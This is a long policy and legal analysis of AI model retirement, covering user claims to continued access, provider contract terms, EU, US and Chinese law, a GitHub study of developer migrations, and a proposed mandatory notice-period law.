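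Researchers also disagree about what is best for the user. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) draws on the psychology of grief to design endings that give people closure and encourage them to seek human company. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* recommends some form of continued access to mental-health tools rather than a shutdown, however well planned. A patient in the middle of treatment and a person mourning a fictional partner may need different things, and nobody seems to have tested either approach on people losing a model.

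### Property

Some writers describe retiring a model as taking away something that belonged to its users. According to Wu's summary, *Deprecation as Dispossession* (2026), by Luo and a co-author listed as "Chen Ying Claude", argues that discontinuing a model can break up established relationships and patterns of use, and that existing legal and ethical frameworks do not adequately address the loss. The subtitle refers to an "emerging civil rights gap". Civil rights mostly protect people from discrimination or from abuse by the state, and it is hard to see either in a company withdrawing a product from all its customers at once. A disabled user who loses an essential tool may have a better case. It is also unclear what users possessed that they could be dispossessed of.

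One proposal is that users have something like a periodic tenancy, such as a monthly rental, which renews automatically until the landlord or tenant gives notice. On this view, each session with an AI is a period, and the tenancy renews whenever the user comes back. The user's disclosures and shaping of the model's replies are like a tenant's improvements to the property. Changing the model's personality would be a "constructive eviction", in which a landlord makes a home unfit to live in, for instance by cutting off the heating, without formally evicting the tenant.

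The provider's terms will describe the arrangement as only a licence, which is permission to use something without owning any part of it. Supporters of the proposal reply that courts sometimes disregard the label in a contract. In *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011), the UK Supreme Court treated car cleaners as workers although their contracts said they were self-employed. The proposal also relies on the American case *Bragg v Linden Research* (2007), in which a player of the online world Second Life lost his virtual land and the court found some of the company's terms unconscionable.

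A court would probably still see a licence. A tenancy is an interest in land, and tenants normally have exclusive possession, meaning they can keep other people out, even the landlord. A user of GPT-4o could not keep anyone out, because millions of others were using the same model at the same time. Looking past the written terms would not help, since in practice, too, a company ran a service and people used it. The court in *Bragg* ruled on a clause forcing the player into arbitration and did not decide that he owned the virtual land.

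Treating users like periodic tenants would protect them less than they might hope. A landlord can end a periodic tenancy by giving notice, traditionally of about one period, and if the period is a single session, the notice could expire the same day. A legislature could require longer notice, but then the protection would come from the statute, and the comparison with land would add little. Users have a more ordinary claim to what they wrote and to the records of their conversations.

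### Why providers should be free to stop

The case against all these claims starts from the freedom most businesses have to stop selling a product, whether because it loses money, because they have a better one, or because they no longer want to make it. Customers are equally free to leave. OpenAI cannot demand that a subscriber stay another year on the grounds that it bought chips expecting their fees.

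Courts are reluctant to order a business to keep operating, even when it has promised to. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket company to reopen a loss-making shop in Sheffield, although its lease required it to stay open. The judges did not want courts to supervise a business for years or force it to trade at a loss, so the landlord could claim only damages. AI users who ask for continued access to a model want a remedy that this landlord was refused despite having an express written promise.

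Some businesses have a duty to serve, including water companies and, traditionally, innkeepers. The usual reason is that customers have no practical alternative. That might one day be true of AI in general, but a duty to supply AI would not require a provider to keep offering a particular model such as GPT-4o, just as an electricity company that must supply power can still close an old power station.

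If the law required providers to keep an old model running, people who never used it would also bear part of the burden. Chips that run the old model cannot serve anyone else, and providers would presumably pass on the cost or release fewer models. Providers might also avoid the requirement by labelling every model a preview or selling only aliases, which would leave customers with less stability than before.

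A legal claim based on attachment could also reward products designed to create it. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. Mobley (2026), in *The Six Harms Doctrine*, classes damage from attachment to an AI as an injury for which courts should hold companies responsible. If the strength of users' attachment decided which models had to stay, the law would give the most manipulative product the most protection and help its maker keep those users paying. Companies might instead avoid creating attachments that they would later have to pay to maintain, but the users would still be left with the product that harmed them.

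Finally, a provider can't guarantee access to a model if its own government orders access cut off. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and that a US export-control order three days later forced it to disable the model for all customers. Any legal right to a model would need an exception for such orders.

### Notice or access?

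These objections are much stronger against continued access than against notice. A provider that must give six months' warning can still end any product, and it knows in advance how long a delay it must pay for. The arguments for users also support notice better than they support continued access.

| Argument | Support for notice | Support for continued access |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Strong, with longer notice for models in longer use | Only where the provider promised it, and then probably as damages |
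| Market failure | Strong, together with a minimum life stated at the time of sale | Weak, if customers can buy longer access |
| Relationship | Strong for companion apps, weaker for general assistants | A limited opt-out period |
| Property | Weak, and users would gain little more than notice if it succeeded | Very weak |

A better argument for access would start from need. Someone in treatment with a mental-health tool, or someone whose disability leaves them no other way to do a task, might reasonably ask to keep the old model until an adequate replacement exists. This claim would cover only particular people for a limited time, and the provider or a regulator would have to decide who qualified.

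Tessera and Janus (2025) raise a different objection in *On Deprecations*, that retirement is wholly or partly irreversible and closes off options too early. This is a reason to preserve the weights so that someone could run the model again, but it does not show that the provider must keep serving it in the meantime.

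## What does existing law already require?

When a provider retires a model, users' rights start with the contract they accepted, and consumer law limits what the provider can put in that contract. European consumers can often end the contract and get some money back, while Americans have few rights beyond the contract itself. None of the laws described here sets a fixed notice period for withdrawing an AI model, though China requires some advance notice when a companion service closes.

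### What the contracts promise

Consumers get better terms in Europe than elsewhere, even from the same company. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also apply in Switzerland and the UK, OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user, though it doesn't promise to offer its services "forever or in their current form". Elsewhere, under its *Terms of Use* (2026), the 30 days apply only to changes in the terms themselves. If OpenAI discontinues its services there, it promises advance notice, without saying how much, and a refund for anything prepaid and unused.

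Anthropic also has two versions of its consumer terms. In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland, its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) provide for at least 30 days' notice, "where feasible", of changes that materially reduce the service. Subscribers who leave because of such a change get a refund for the unused part of a subscription bought on Anthropic's website. In most other countries, Anthropic reserves the right to discontinue services "at any time without notice", although it will "strive" to give reasonable warning, and it generally gives no refund unless the law requires one.

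Google (2026) tells users in the European Economic Area that it stops offering services only for "valid reasons" and gives "reasonable advance notice by email", except in urgent situations. These users can end the contract if a change has more than a minor negative effect on them.

These promises may not cover the retirement of a single model. OpenAI's "services" are ChatGPT and its other products for individuals, and GPT-4o was one option inside ChatGPT, which remained available. Outside Europe, OpenAI could therefore argue in February 2026 that it had not discontinued a service and owed nobody notice or a refund.

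OpenAI would have had more difficulty in Europe, where its promise of 30 days' notice also covers changes to the services, because GPT-4o's users got only fifteen days. If the same terms already applied in January, a European subscriber could argue that OpenAI broke its contract. OpenAI might reply that removing a little-used model was not a material change. But the promise covers changes that "materially adversely impact you", so the effect on the particular subscriber seems to matter more than the model's overall popularity.

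Business customers sign different contracts. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI agrees to notify a customer if an update materially reduces what the services can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is hardly enough time to test a replacement, and must give thirty days' written notice. Fees are generally non-refundable. A customer that promised a minimum spend may also have to pay the rest at once, unless it ended the contract "for cause".

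Developers may have a better argument under another term of the same agreement, in which OpenAI warrants that the services will match its documentation. If "documentation" includes the published retirement policy, giving three months' notice for GPT-4o instead of six could breach the contract. Even then, a developer normally could not recover lost profits, or damages exceeding what it had paid OpenAI over the previous twelve months.

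Experimental and user-built products get less protection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow the company to remove custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have configured, at any time without notice. Some people may use these GPTs as companions or work tools. Google Cloud makes its deprecation policy part of the customer's contract, but the policy excludes versions not yet released for general use. Notice under that policy varies by product. In June 2025, for example, Google Cloud gave customers a year to stop using one software module and three months to stop using its first two generations of image models.

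### Consumers in the European Union

The EU rule that best fits model retirement is Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, a 2019 law on digital products that consumers buy or, in many cases, get in exchange for their personal data. Article 19 applies when a business changes an ongoing service for reasons other than keeping it up to the agreed standard. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not have to pay extra, and the business must explain the change clearly.

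Consumers gain further rights if the change harms their access or use in more than a minor way. The business must tell them "reasonably in advance", in a form they can keep, what will change and when. They can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later, and recover what they prepaid for the remaining period. This 30-day period is only a deadline for ending the contract, and the directive does not define how much advance notice is reasonable.

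A provider can avoid giving consumers this right to leave by letting them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. EU law therefore already recognises continued access as one way to treat customers fairly, but a provider may instead stop running the old model and accept losing some subscribers.

Courts would have to decide whether losing one model among several is more than a minor harm. The directive's preamble calls for an objective assessment based on the service's purpose and the normal features of similar services. A subscriber has a fairly good case if the replacement model can't perform a function they relied on. The case is harder for someone who misses GPT-4o's warmth, since a particular manner is not obviously a normal feature of a general assistant. The same loss might count for more in a companion app, where the manner is much of what the customer pays for.

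The provider's advertising also matters. Under the same directive, a continuous service must match its description in the contract for as long as the contract runs. A company that sold a subscription as including GPT-4o by name would be more exposed to legal claims for retiring it than one that sold "access to our latest models".

Under another EU law, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, such as one that lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds for doing so. Another lets the business change a product's characteristics without a valid reason stated in the contract.

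Anthropic's right to discontinue services without notice would probably fail this test, which may be why the company leaves it out of its European terms. The "where feasible" wording is more likely to pass, because Anthropic names the emergencies it covers, such as preventing abuse or fixing a security problem. Even if a court strikes out a term, the consumer does not automatically gain a set notice period.

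Few people will sue over a subscription of about €20 a month. The Representative Actions Directive lets approved bodies, such as consumer organisations, seek compensation or an injunction on their behalf for breaches of either law. An injunction against retiring a model at short notice would probably come too late for the model in dispute, but it could protect users when the provider retires another.

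The European Commission also plans to update consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could become law. In its 2025 consultation, the Commission asked about manipulative interfaces, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Those topics mainly concern how companies win and keep customers, so anyone who wants the Act to cover product withdrawals may have to argue for adding them.

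### Businesses in the European Union

Consumer law doesn't protect a company that has built its software on a model. Most of the other EU laws that might seem to protect it deal with a different problem.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires a platform that stops serving a business to give it 30 days' notice and reasons, with some exceptions. But it covers only services that connect businesses with consumers. Google (2024) gave the Google Play app store as an example in an earlier version of its terms. A company that pays for a model through an API is buying a component for its own product, so the regulation normally wouldn't apply. It might protect a developer who sells through an AI company's app store if their app is removed, but not if the model behind the app is retired. The regulation may not last, because the Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025 as part of a package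 to simplify digital law.

The Data Act's switching rules, which have applied since September 2025, help customers move between cloud services and similar products. Anthropic's European consumer terms include a procedure for such moves. A user gives two months' notice, and Anthropic then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. Anthropic keeps the service running during the move, and the user then has another 30 days to collect their data.

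These rules are written for customers who want to leave, so they don't help one who wants to stay with an old model. Asking to switch would not keep the model unchanged during the move, because the ordinary terms still apply and allow Anthropic to change its services. Customers also couldn't take the weights with them, because the Data Act excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property from the data they can export.

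Banks and other financial firms have the strongest legal protection. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to them since January 2025. A bank that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have a tested plan for leaving that supplier. Its contract must also require the supplier to keep the service going for an adequate transition period, which is close to a temporary obligation to continue access.

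However, DORA places the main duty on the bank, which must get the supplier to agree. The transition period is also designed for the end of a contract, whereas an AI provider usually retires a model and keeps serving the customer with a newer one. A careful bank would therefore name the model snapshot it depends on in the contract and negotiate what happens when the provider retires it, but a five-person accountancy practice has no comparable law to rely on.

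The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not require providers to warn users before an ordinary retirement or to keep a model available. Companies that make general-purpose models must mainly document them, adopt a copyright policy and give information to firms that build on them. Those that make the most powerful models have additional safety duties. The Act's rules on withdrawal mostly cover removing unsafe or unlawful systems from the market.

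The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, could make a model's retirement more expensive for firms that build such systems on it. Once the rules apply, replacing the underlying model may count as a "substantial modification", and the firm would then need time to reassess the whole system as well as to rewrite its code. The provider of a high-risk system must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Regulators could consult this documentation long after the model was gone, but a scientist could not use it to repeat an experiment.

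### Getting conversations and data out

Users who lose access to a model may still be able to keep their records. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets users obtain personal data they "provided" to a service in a machine-readable format and send it to another service. The right applies when a service processes the data automatically under a contract or with the user's consent, as most consumer chatbots do.

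The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, points out that regulators read "provided" to include what a user typed and the service's logs of their activity, but not what the company inferred by analysing the user. The post concludes that prompts are well protected, but the chatbot's replies and any profile built from the conversations may not be. Someone trying to preserve a companion might therefore get their own messages without the replies, which would be a poor record of the relationship.

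Other EU rules fill part of this gap. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, including inferences, though not necessarily in a format that another service can use. Consumers who end a contract under the Digital Content Directive can usually also recover other content they provided or created with the service. The Data Act defines exportable data to include both input and output. If courts decide that the Data Act covers chatbots, The AI Downside may be too pessimistic about Europe in concluding that none of these laws guarantees users their chat logs.

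The blog also mentions a portability right in California and points out that a legal right to data does not guarantee a working export button. Users most need to export their data when a whole service closes, since their conversations normally stay in the account when only a model is retired. With a full transcript, a user can show a new model how the old one wrote, but the new model may still answer differently.

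### United States

American consumers depend mostly on general rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal rules. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

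The rule against deception could apply if a company sold annual subscriptions by promoting a model it had already decided to retire, or promised "plenty of notice" that it never meant to give. The rule would be much harder to use against a provider that promised nothing and gave little warning.

The ban on unfair practices might seem a better fit, since subscribers cannot stop a retirement. The FTC came close to applying it to a discontinued product in 2016, when it investigated Nest, a maker of smart-home devices, for shutting down the servers behind a $300 hub called Revolv. FTC staff were concerned that making the hubs useless would cause substantial injury that buyers could not reasonably avoid. They closed the case without action, partly because few hubs had been sold and Nest was offering full refunds.

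A chat subscriber has a weaker case than a Revolv owner because the subscriber bought no device, pays month by month and can still use ChatGPT with another model. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which rules out most of the harm the #keep4o protesters described. Individuals also cannot sue under the FTC Act. Many state consumer laws allow private claims, but OpenAI's terms require individual arbitration for most disputes and prohibit class actions.

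State laws on companion chatbots have focused on suicide, children and users who mistake the chatbot for a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors to take breaks. New York has required a similar procedure since November 2025, along with regular reminders that the companion is not human. Neither law requires notice when an operator changes or discontinues a companion. California's automatic renewal law does require notice of a material change to a subscription's terms, but a company could argue that replacing a model doesn't change the terms.

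### China

China has gone further than California or New York by regulating how a companion service ends. Five government bodies issued the Interim Measures for what the official English press calls "anthropomorphic AI interactive services". *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that the measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 20 requires a provider that stops offering such a service to tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, to promptly publish an announcement. It sets no minimum notice period, so one day's warning might comply.

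The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. It is therefore unclear whether the Measures cover general assistants, because one person may use the same chatbot for spreadsheets and another as a partner. The firm also thinks the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

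Article 20 requires a provider to give notice when it stops the service. If a companion app replaced its model overnight and kept the same name and character on the screen, the provider could say the service had never stopped. Article 20 would then not help users like those who lost the Replika they knew in 2023.

The penalties are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order the company to correct the violation. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins convert to about $1,500 to $15,000. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. An order to stop the service would do little to deter a company that has just closed it, and neither would a fine this size if the company is large. Bad publicity or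 pressure from the regulator may be a stronger deterrent.

Article 16 gives users something more definite by requiring providers to let them copy and delete their interaction data, including chat histories. The Measures also address the dependence that can make a closure painful. Providers may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and providers must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

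Doubao closed its user-built agents on the day the Measures took effect, and Qwen, the AI service of the Chinese company Alibaba, closed agents the same month. Doubao gave eleven days' notice, which would have satisfied Article 20, and extra time to save records, which fit the purpose of Article 16. The date suggests, but does not prove, that the new rules contributed to Doubao's decision. A provider of emotional companions now has to carry out safety assessments, identify minors and keep virtual partners away from them, and closing the agents avoids those duties. If Doubao closed them for that reason, a law that regulates dependence on AI companions caused some users to lose theirs, and its notice rule did little to soften the loss.

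### One subscriber, two weeks' notice

Suppose someone pays $20 for a chat app on the first of each month. On one of those payment dates, the company announces that it will remove the subscriber's preferred model on the fifteenth. The app will continue with newer models, and no safety emergency requires the removal. The subscriber's rights depend on where they live and which company provides the app.

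| Subscriber | Is two weeks too short? | What they can probably get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI customer in the EU | Yes, if the loss is material to them | A refund for unused time if they leave, and damages for a loss they can prove |
| Anthropic customer in the EU | Yes, if the change materially reduces the service and 30 days was feasible | A refund for unused time if they leave |
| Google customer in the EU | Unclear, since the standard is "reasonable" notice | A refund for unused time if the harm is more than minor and they leave |
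| OpenAI or Anthropic customer in the US | Not under the contract | Usually only the right to cancel future payments |
| User of a Chinese general assistant | Probably not, because the service continues | A copy of their chats, if the Measures cover the service |

Even European subscribers do not recover much. A monthly subscriber who cancels on the day the provider retires the model would get back about $10. Someone who had prepaid $240 for a year and had ten months left would get about $200, which might make a company more cautious about selling annual plans shortly before a retirement. But subscribers have to cancel to get the refund, so they also lose access to the newer models.

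Damages could in principle be higher for a European whose contract promised 30 days. The subscriber would have to show a loss from the missing two weeks, such as the pay for a job they couldn't finish. In the United States, OpenAI's terms limit its total liability to the subscriber's last twelve months of payments or $100, whichever is more, so this subscriber could recover at most $240.

None of them is likely to get the model back. A European court could perhaps order a provider to keep it running for the rest of the promised 30 days, but only if someone asked in time and the judge treated the matter as urgent. A company that wants its chips back sooner can give two weeks' notice, pay the few refunds that people request, and still make more money than if it had waited the full 30 days.

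## Would a mandatory notice period work?

A legal minimum notice period would stop providers from giving just two weeks' notice and paying the few refunds that people request. But longer notice helps only if customers use the time to move. The best evidence on whether they do comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

### How developers respond to a retirement

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to code) that moved a project off a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had deprecated. Kim found 22,555 such commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026, and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. For 3,933 of these, the shutdown date had already passed, so Kim could check whether the developer moved before or after it.

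Two researchers read a sample of 300 matches and judged that only 62% were real moves away from the retired model. Most of the others were routine updates to model lists, or commits that only mentioned the model's name. False matches were more common before shutdown, so Kim weighted the results to allow for this. After weighting, an estimated 82% of migrations (margin of error 79% to 84%) were what Kim calls reactive, meaning that developers made them after the shutdown date.

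The two researchers classed 40% of the reactive migrations as repairs to software in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. So about a third of all migrations (40% of the 82% that were reactive) were clearly repairs made after the model was no longer available. The real share could be higher, since programmers don't always record what went wrong.

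Only 9% of reactive migrations came within a week of shutdown, and 27% within a month. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the software had hidden the failure, such as by showing an apology or an empty result. One app for identifying breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. These silent failures may be worse for the public than an outage, because people can go on trusting the answers.

The amount of code that developers had to change depended on how they had used the model. The figures below are medians.

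| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts to the model | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Has the model search a store of documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Changing six lines of code takes very little work, but the line count doesn't include the time a careful firm would spend checking the new model's answers. Most of these developers seem to have done little checking, since fewer than 5% of the commit messages mentioned a set of tests for the model's output.

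Only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than other developers. Kim argues that providers would therefore lose few customers by giving longer notice.

### How much does longer notice help?

Kim also used a logistic regression to estimate how the length of notice, measured as the natural logarithm of the number of days, affects the chance that a migration is reactive. The weighted coefficient was −1.36, so multiplying the length of notice by *k* multiplies the odds of a reactive migration by *k* to the power −1.36. For example, doubling the notice cuts the odds by about 61%.

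The odds are the reactive share divided by the remaining share. For Anthropic's customers, who mostly had about two months' notice, Kim estimates that 89% of migrations were reactive. If we take that as the result of 60 days' notice, the model gives these predictions for longer periods:

| Notice | Odds of a reactive migration | Predicted reactive share | Share Kim observed, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
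| 60 days | 0.89 ÷ 0.11 = 8.09 | 89% (starting point) | 79–97% in four retirements with 60–62 days |
| 180 days | 8.09 × (180 ÷ 60)^−1.36 = 1.82 | 1.82 ÷ 2.82, or about 65% | 59–97% in four retirements with 179–183 days |
| 365 days | 8.09 × (365 ÷ 60)^−1.36 = 0.69 | 0.69 ÷ 1.69, or about 41% | 14% in one retirement |

The predictions don't fit the longer periods well. If we pool the commits in each group, about 85% of migrations were reactive with two months' notice and about 81% with six months'. Tripling the notice made almost no difference in the raw data. The slope depends heavily on the single case with a year's notice.

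That case, the Assistants API, was unusual. Its customers had to rewrite code instead of changing a model's name, which may have made them plan ahead. They also had more than a year's warning. *Deprecation Notice*, a customer's post on the software company Zoho's help forum, quotes an August 2025 email in which OpenAI says it had shared its plan earlier that year.

The short notices in this comparison all came from Anthropic and the long ones from OpenAI, so some of the apparent effect of notice could come from differences between the two companies' customers. The sample also consists of public projects, many of which may be hobbies, and it leaves out developers who never migrated. A bank with a team of engineers might do better than these projects. Still, Kim found that popular projects were just as late as obscure ones. Experience didn't help either. Among the 85 projects that went through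 at least two retirements, the reactive share was 73% both at the first retirement and at later ones.

So the evidence that a year's notice works comes from one unusual case, and there is little evidence that six months' notice makes inattentive developers move in time. The better argument for six months is that even attentive customers may need it. A firm may have to find money for the work, test the replacement and get the result approved, which can take more than 60 days even if it starts at once. For example, Digital Matters warns that GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4o, by default reasons before it answers, which can slow replies and break older website plug-ins. Customers have three months to deal with that, including Christmas and New Year.

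### Dates that move

Developers hardly reacted to the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google gave an "earliest" shutdown date when it released the model, later set a firm date of 31 March 2026, and in early March postponed it to 1 June. According to Kim, developers moved off the model at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February through July, apart from a small dip after the postponement. They didn't rush to switch before either date, and repairs didn't surge afterwards. By contrast, three of Anthropic's retirements with firm dates and about 60 days' notice each produced 25 times the usual number of fixes in the following week.

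Kim cannot tell whether Google switched the model off gradually or whether these projects simply depended on it less. But it would be natural for developers not to hurry if they expect the shutdown date to move.

Other companies also leave retirement dates open. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of o1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini, and GPT-4o* (2025) announced a delay in removing o3-mini from GitHub's coding assistant and said only that a new timeline would follow "soon". Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, and its retirement date is still "to be announced".

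A notice law should therefore start the notice period only when the provider names a calendar date. An "earliest" date is useful for planning but shouldn't count as notice. Providers should be allowed to postpone, since that helps people who are running late, but they should have to name the new date at the same time and shouldn't be allowed to move it earlier.

The notice must also specify exactly which model names will stop working. Digital Matters notes that OpenAI's October notice listed dated snapshots of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, while most website plug-ins use the names without dates. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether `gpt-5-mini` will survive the shutdown of its only listed snapshot. OpenAI's list now includes both the snapshot and the undated name, and Anthropic's recent notices state that the undated name will stop working too. In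 another thread, *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a user complains that a notice listed a model name that had never existed.

### Notice for medicines and medical devices

Some drug manufacturers must by law give notice before they stop supplying a medicine that patients can't easily replace. These laws are useful examples of how to draft a notice requirement and what can go wrong with one. They don't show that AI customers deserve equally long notice, because losing a medicine is usually much worse than losing an AI model.

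In the United States, section 506C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of certain prescription drugs to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) six months before they permanently stop production. FDA's *Drug Shortages* explains that a manufacturer that cannot give six months' notice must notify the agency as soon as practicable, and at the latest five business days after production stops. The manufacturer must also give its reasons. An older version of the law, U.S. Code's *21 USC 356c*, applied only to a drug's sole manufacturer, which could shorten the six months by certifying that it had good cause.

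The EU has had a similar rule for medical devices since January 2025. Under Article 10a of the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must normally give six months' notice if it can reasonably foresee that ending supply could cause serious harm. The manufacturer must notify the regulator and everyone it supplies directly, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *EU guidance to manufacturers withdrawing a medical device from the EU market*. Distributors must then pass the notice on to their own customers.

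Six months is not a universal standard, even for medicines. *State of the European Union's early notification obligation for drug shortages* reports that EU law sets a minimum of two months, while some European countries require three to twelve months for at least some drugs. Canada has proposed doubling its notice period from six months to twelve, according to Pharma in Brief's *Drug shortages new requirements proposed for the Food and Drug Regulations* (2025).

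Early warning seems to help when someone can act on it. In 2012 the FDA said it had prevented 128 drug shortages in the six months after an executive order encouraged manufacturers to report problems early, and its commissioner credited the reports (Pink Sheet). The agency publicised this figure while Congress was considering making such reports compulsory, so it had a reason to present the results favourably. A later comparison suggests that the response also matters. HealthDay's *Supply chain issues less likely to yield drug shortages in Canada* (2024) describes a study of 104 supply problems that manufacturers had reported in both the United States and Canada. Shortages followed in 49% of the US cases and 34% of the Canadian ones.

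Getting firms to comply is harder. The FDA must send a letter to any firm that fails to give the required notice, but that is a mild penalty. Gomez (2026), in *Drug Amount Reporting*, says the agency has named more than 7,700 companies that did not file required reports on the amounts of drugs they made in 2024. That is a separate duty, and firms may take discontinuation notices more seriously, but it shows that many companies ignore a reporting duty when doing so has few consequences.

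Too many notices can also be a problem. Finland's medicines agency published every shortage warning it received, and by 2018 there were so many that the system no longer served its purpose, according to *A regulatory perspective on the availability of medicines and medicine shortages*. The agency planned to add the warnings to each medicine's entry in the official register so that doctors could see them when prescribing.

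Article 10a has a different weakness, because manufacturers must judge whether a withdrawal could cause serious harm. Citeline's *Legal Overview Of MDR’s ‘Overly Broad And Vague Article 10a’* reports a German law firm's complaint that the rule creates "a massive administrative burden". In April 2026 the European Commission added a decision tree to its guidance to help manufacturers work out when they must notify, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. An AI law could avoid this difficulty by requiring notice of every retirement.

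Notice of an AI retirement also needs to reach users. A medicines regulator can respond to notice by looking for another manufacturer, but no other company can supply GPT-4o, so telling only a regulator would achieve little.

### What a notice law could require

The law should apply whenever a provider stops answering requests with the model the customer chose. That would cover a model that returns an error, one that disappears from a chat app, and one whose requests the provider redirects to a successor. These minimum periods would be a reasonable start:

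| What the provider withdraws | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| A generally available model in an API | 6 months |
| A whole toolkit, or a fine-tuned model that customers cannot retrain on a successor | 12 months |
| A model in a chat or companion app | 60 days |
| A preview | 2 weeks, but only during its first 6 months |
| The model behind an alias | 2 weeks, while the old snapshot stays available for its own notice period |

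A six-month notice period would make OpenAI's current promise for mainstream models a legal duty and triple Anthropic's minimum notice. Fine-tuned models would get a longer period because they require extra work, a problem OpenAI's customers already face. The company will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4o and every fine-tuned version of it. Customers who want a fine-tuned replacement will have to go elsewhere.

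Nobody has measured how much notice users of chat apps need. They have no code to change, but they may want to save conversations and try other models. Sixty days falls between the 30 and 90 days that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users in May 2026, and a California bill on discontinued video games would also require 60 days. China's rule for companion services sets no minimum, so users can't tell from it how much notice they will get. If the same model will stay in the API for months anyway, keeping it in the app for 60 days should cost the provider relatively little.

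Aliases need a separate rule because they are meant to move from one model to the next, and requiring six months' notice of every switch would make them useless. The law could instead require providers to say which snapshot an alias points to and keep that snapshot available under its own name, so that anyone who dislikes the new model can stay on the old one for a while. Together with the time limit on previews, this would stop providers from avoiding the law by relabelling their models.

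The warning should appear where the model is in use. Emails go to whoever opened the account, who is sometimes an outside contractor. Several developers in Kim's sample learned of a retirement from an error message. OpenAI and Microsoft already publish retirement dates in a form that software can read, but this helps only developers who have written a program to check them. Kim recommends putting a warning in the API's responses so it reaches the running software. In a chat app, the provider could show the date beside the model's name.

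Some developers will ignore those warnings too. Near the end of the notice period, a provider could switch the model off for a few minutes at announced times, which software companies call a brownout. Software that hadn't been updated would then fail briefly, while the provider could still restore the old model. Providers should exempt customers for whom even a short outage would be dangerous.

Small companies would need some relief. A start-up that is running out of money cannot serve a model for six more months, so the full notice periods could apply only above a certain revenue or number of users. Smaller providers would have to give as much notice as practicable, as in American drug law. A company that builds an app on someone else's model cannot give more notice than it gets, but the law could require it to pass the warning on within a few days. A cloud company that sets its own retirement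 dates should have to give the full notice.

A safety exception should let a provider withdraw a model at once if continuing to serve it would create a serious risk. The provider would then have five business days to send its reasons to a regulator and publish a summary. Government orders to cut off access would also qualify. The exception should be narrower than OpenAI's, which also covers compliance concerns. The regulator would need the power to fine a company that used the exception merely to save money.

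In other cases the law would be fairly easy to enforce, because the provider's own announcement shows whether the notice is long enough. Digital Matters, for example, spotted the short notice for GPT-4o within a week. A regulator could order a later date while the model was still running, which would help customers more than compensation afterwards.

### Delay, chips and ignored warnings

A six-month notice period need not delay retirements if providers decide on them earlier. Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and will retire it on 22 January 2027. To keep that date under a six-month rule, it would have had to announce the retirement by 22 July. It had not released Opus 5.5, the replacement it now recommends, by then, but customers could have moved to Opus 4.8. The main burden on providers would be committing to a date before they know what demand will be or how many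 chips will be available. A provider that decided as late as Anthropic did would have to serve the old model for about four more months.

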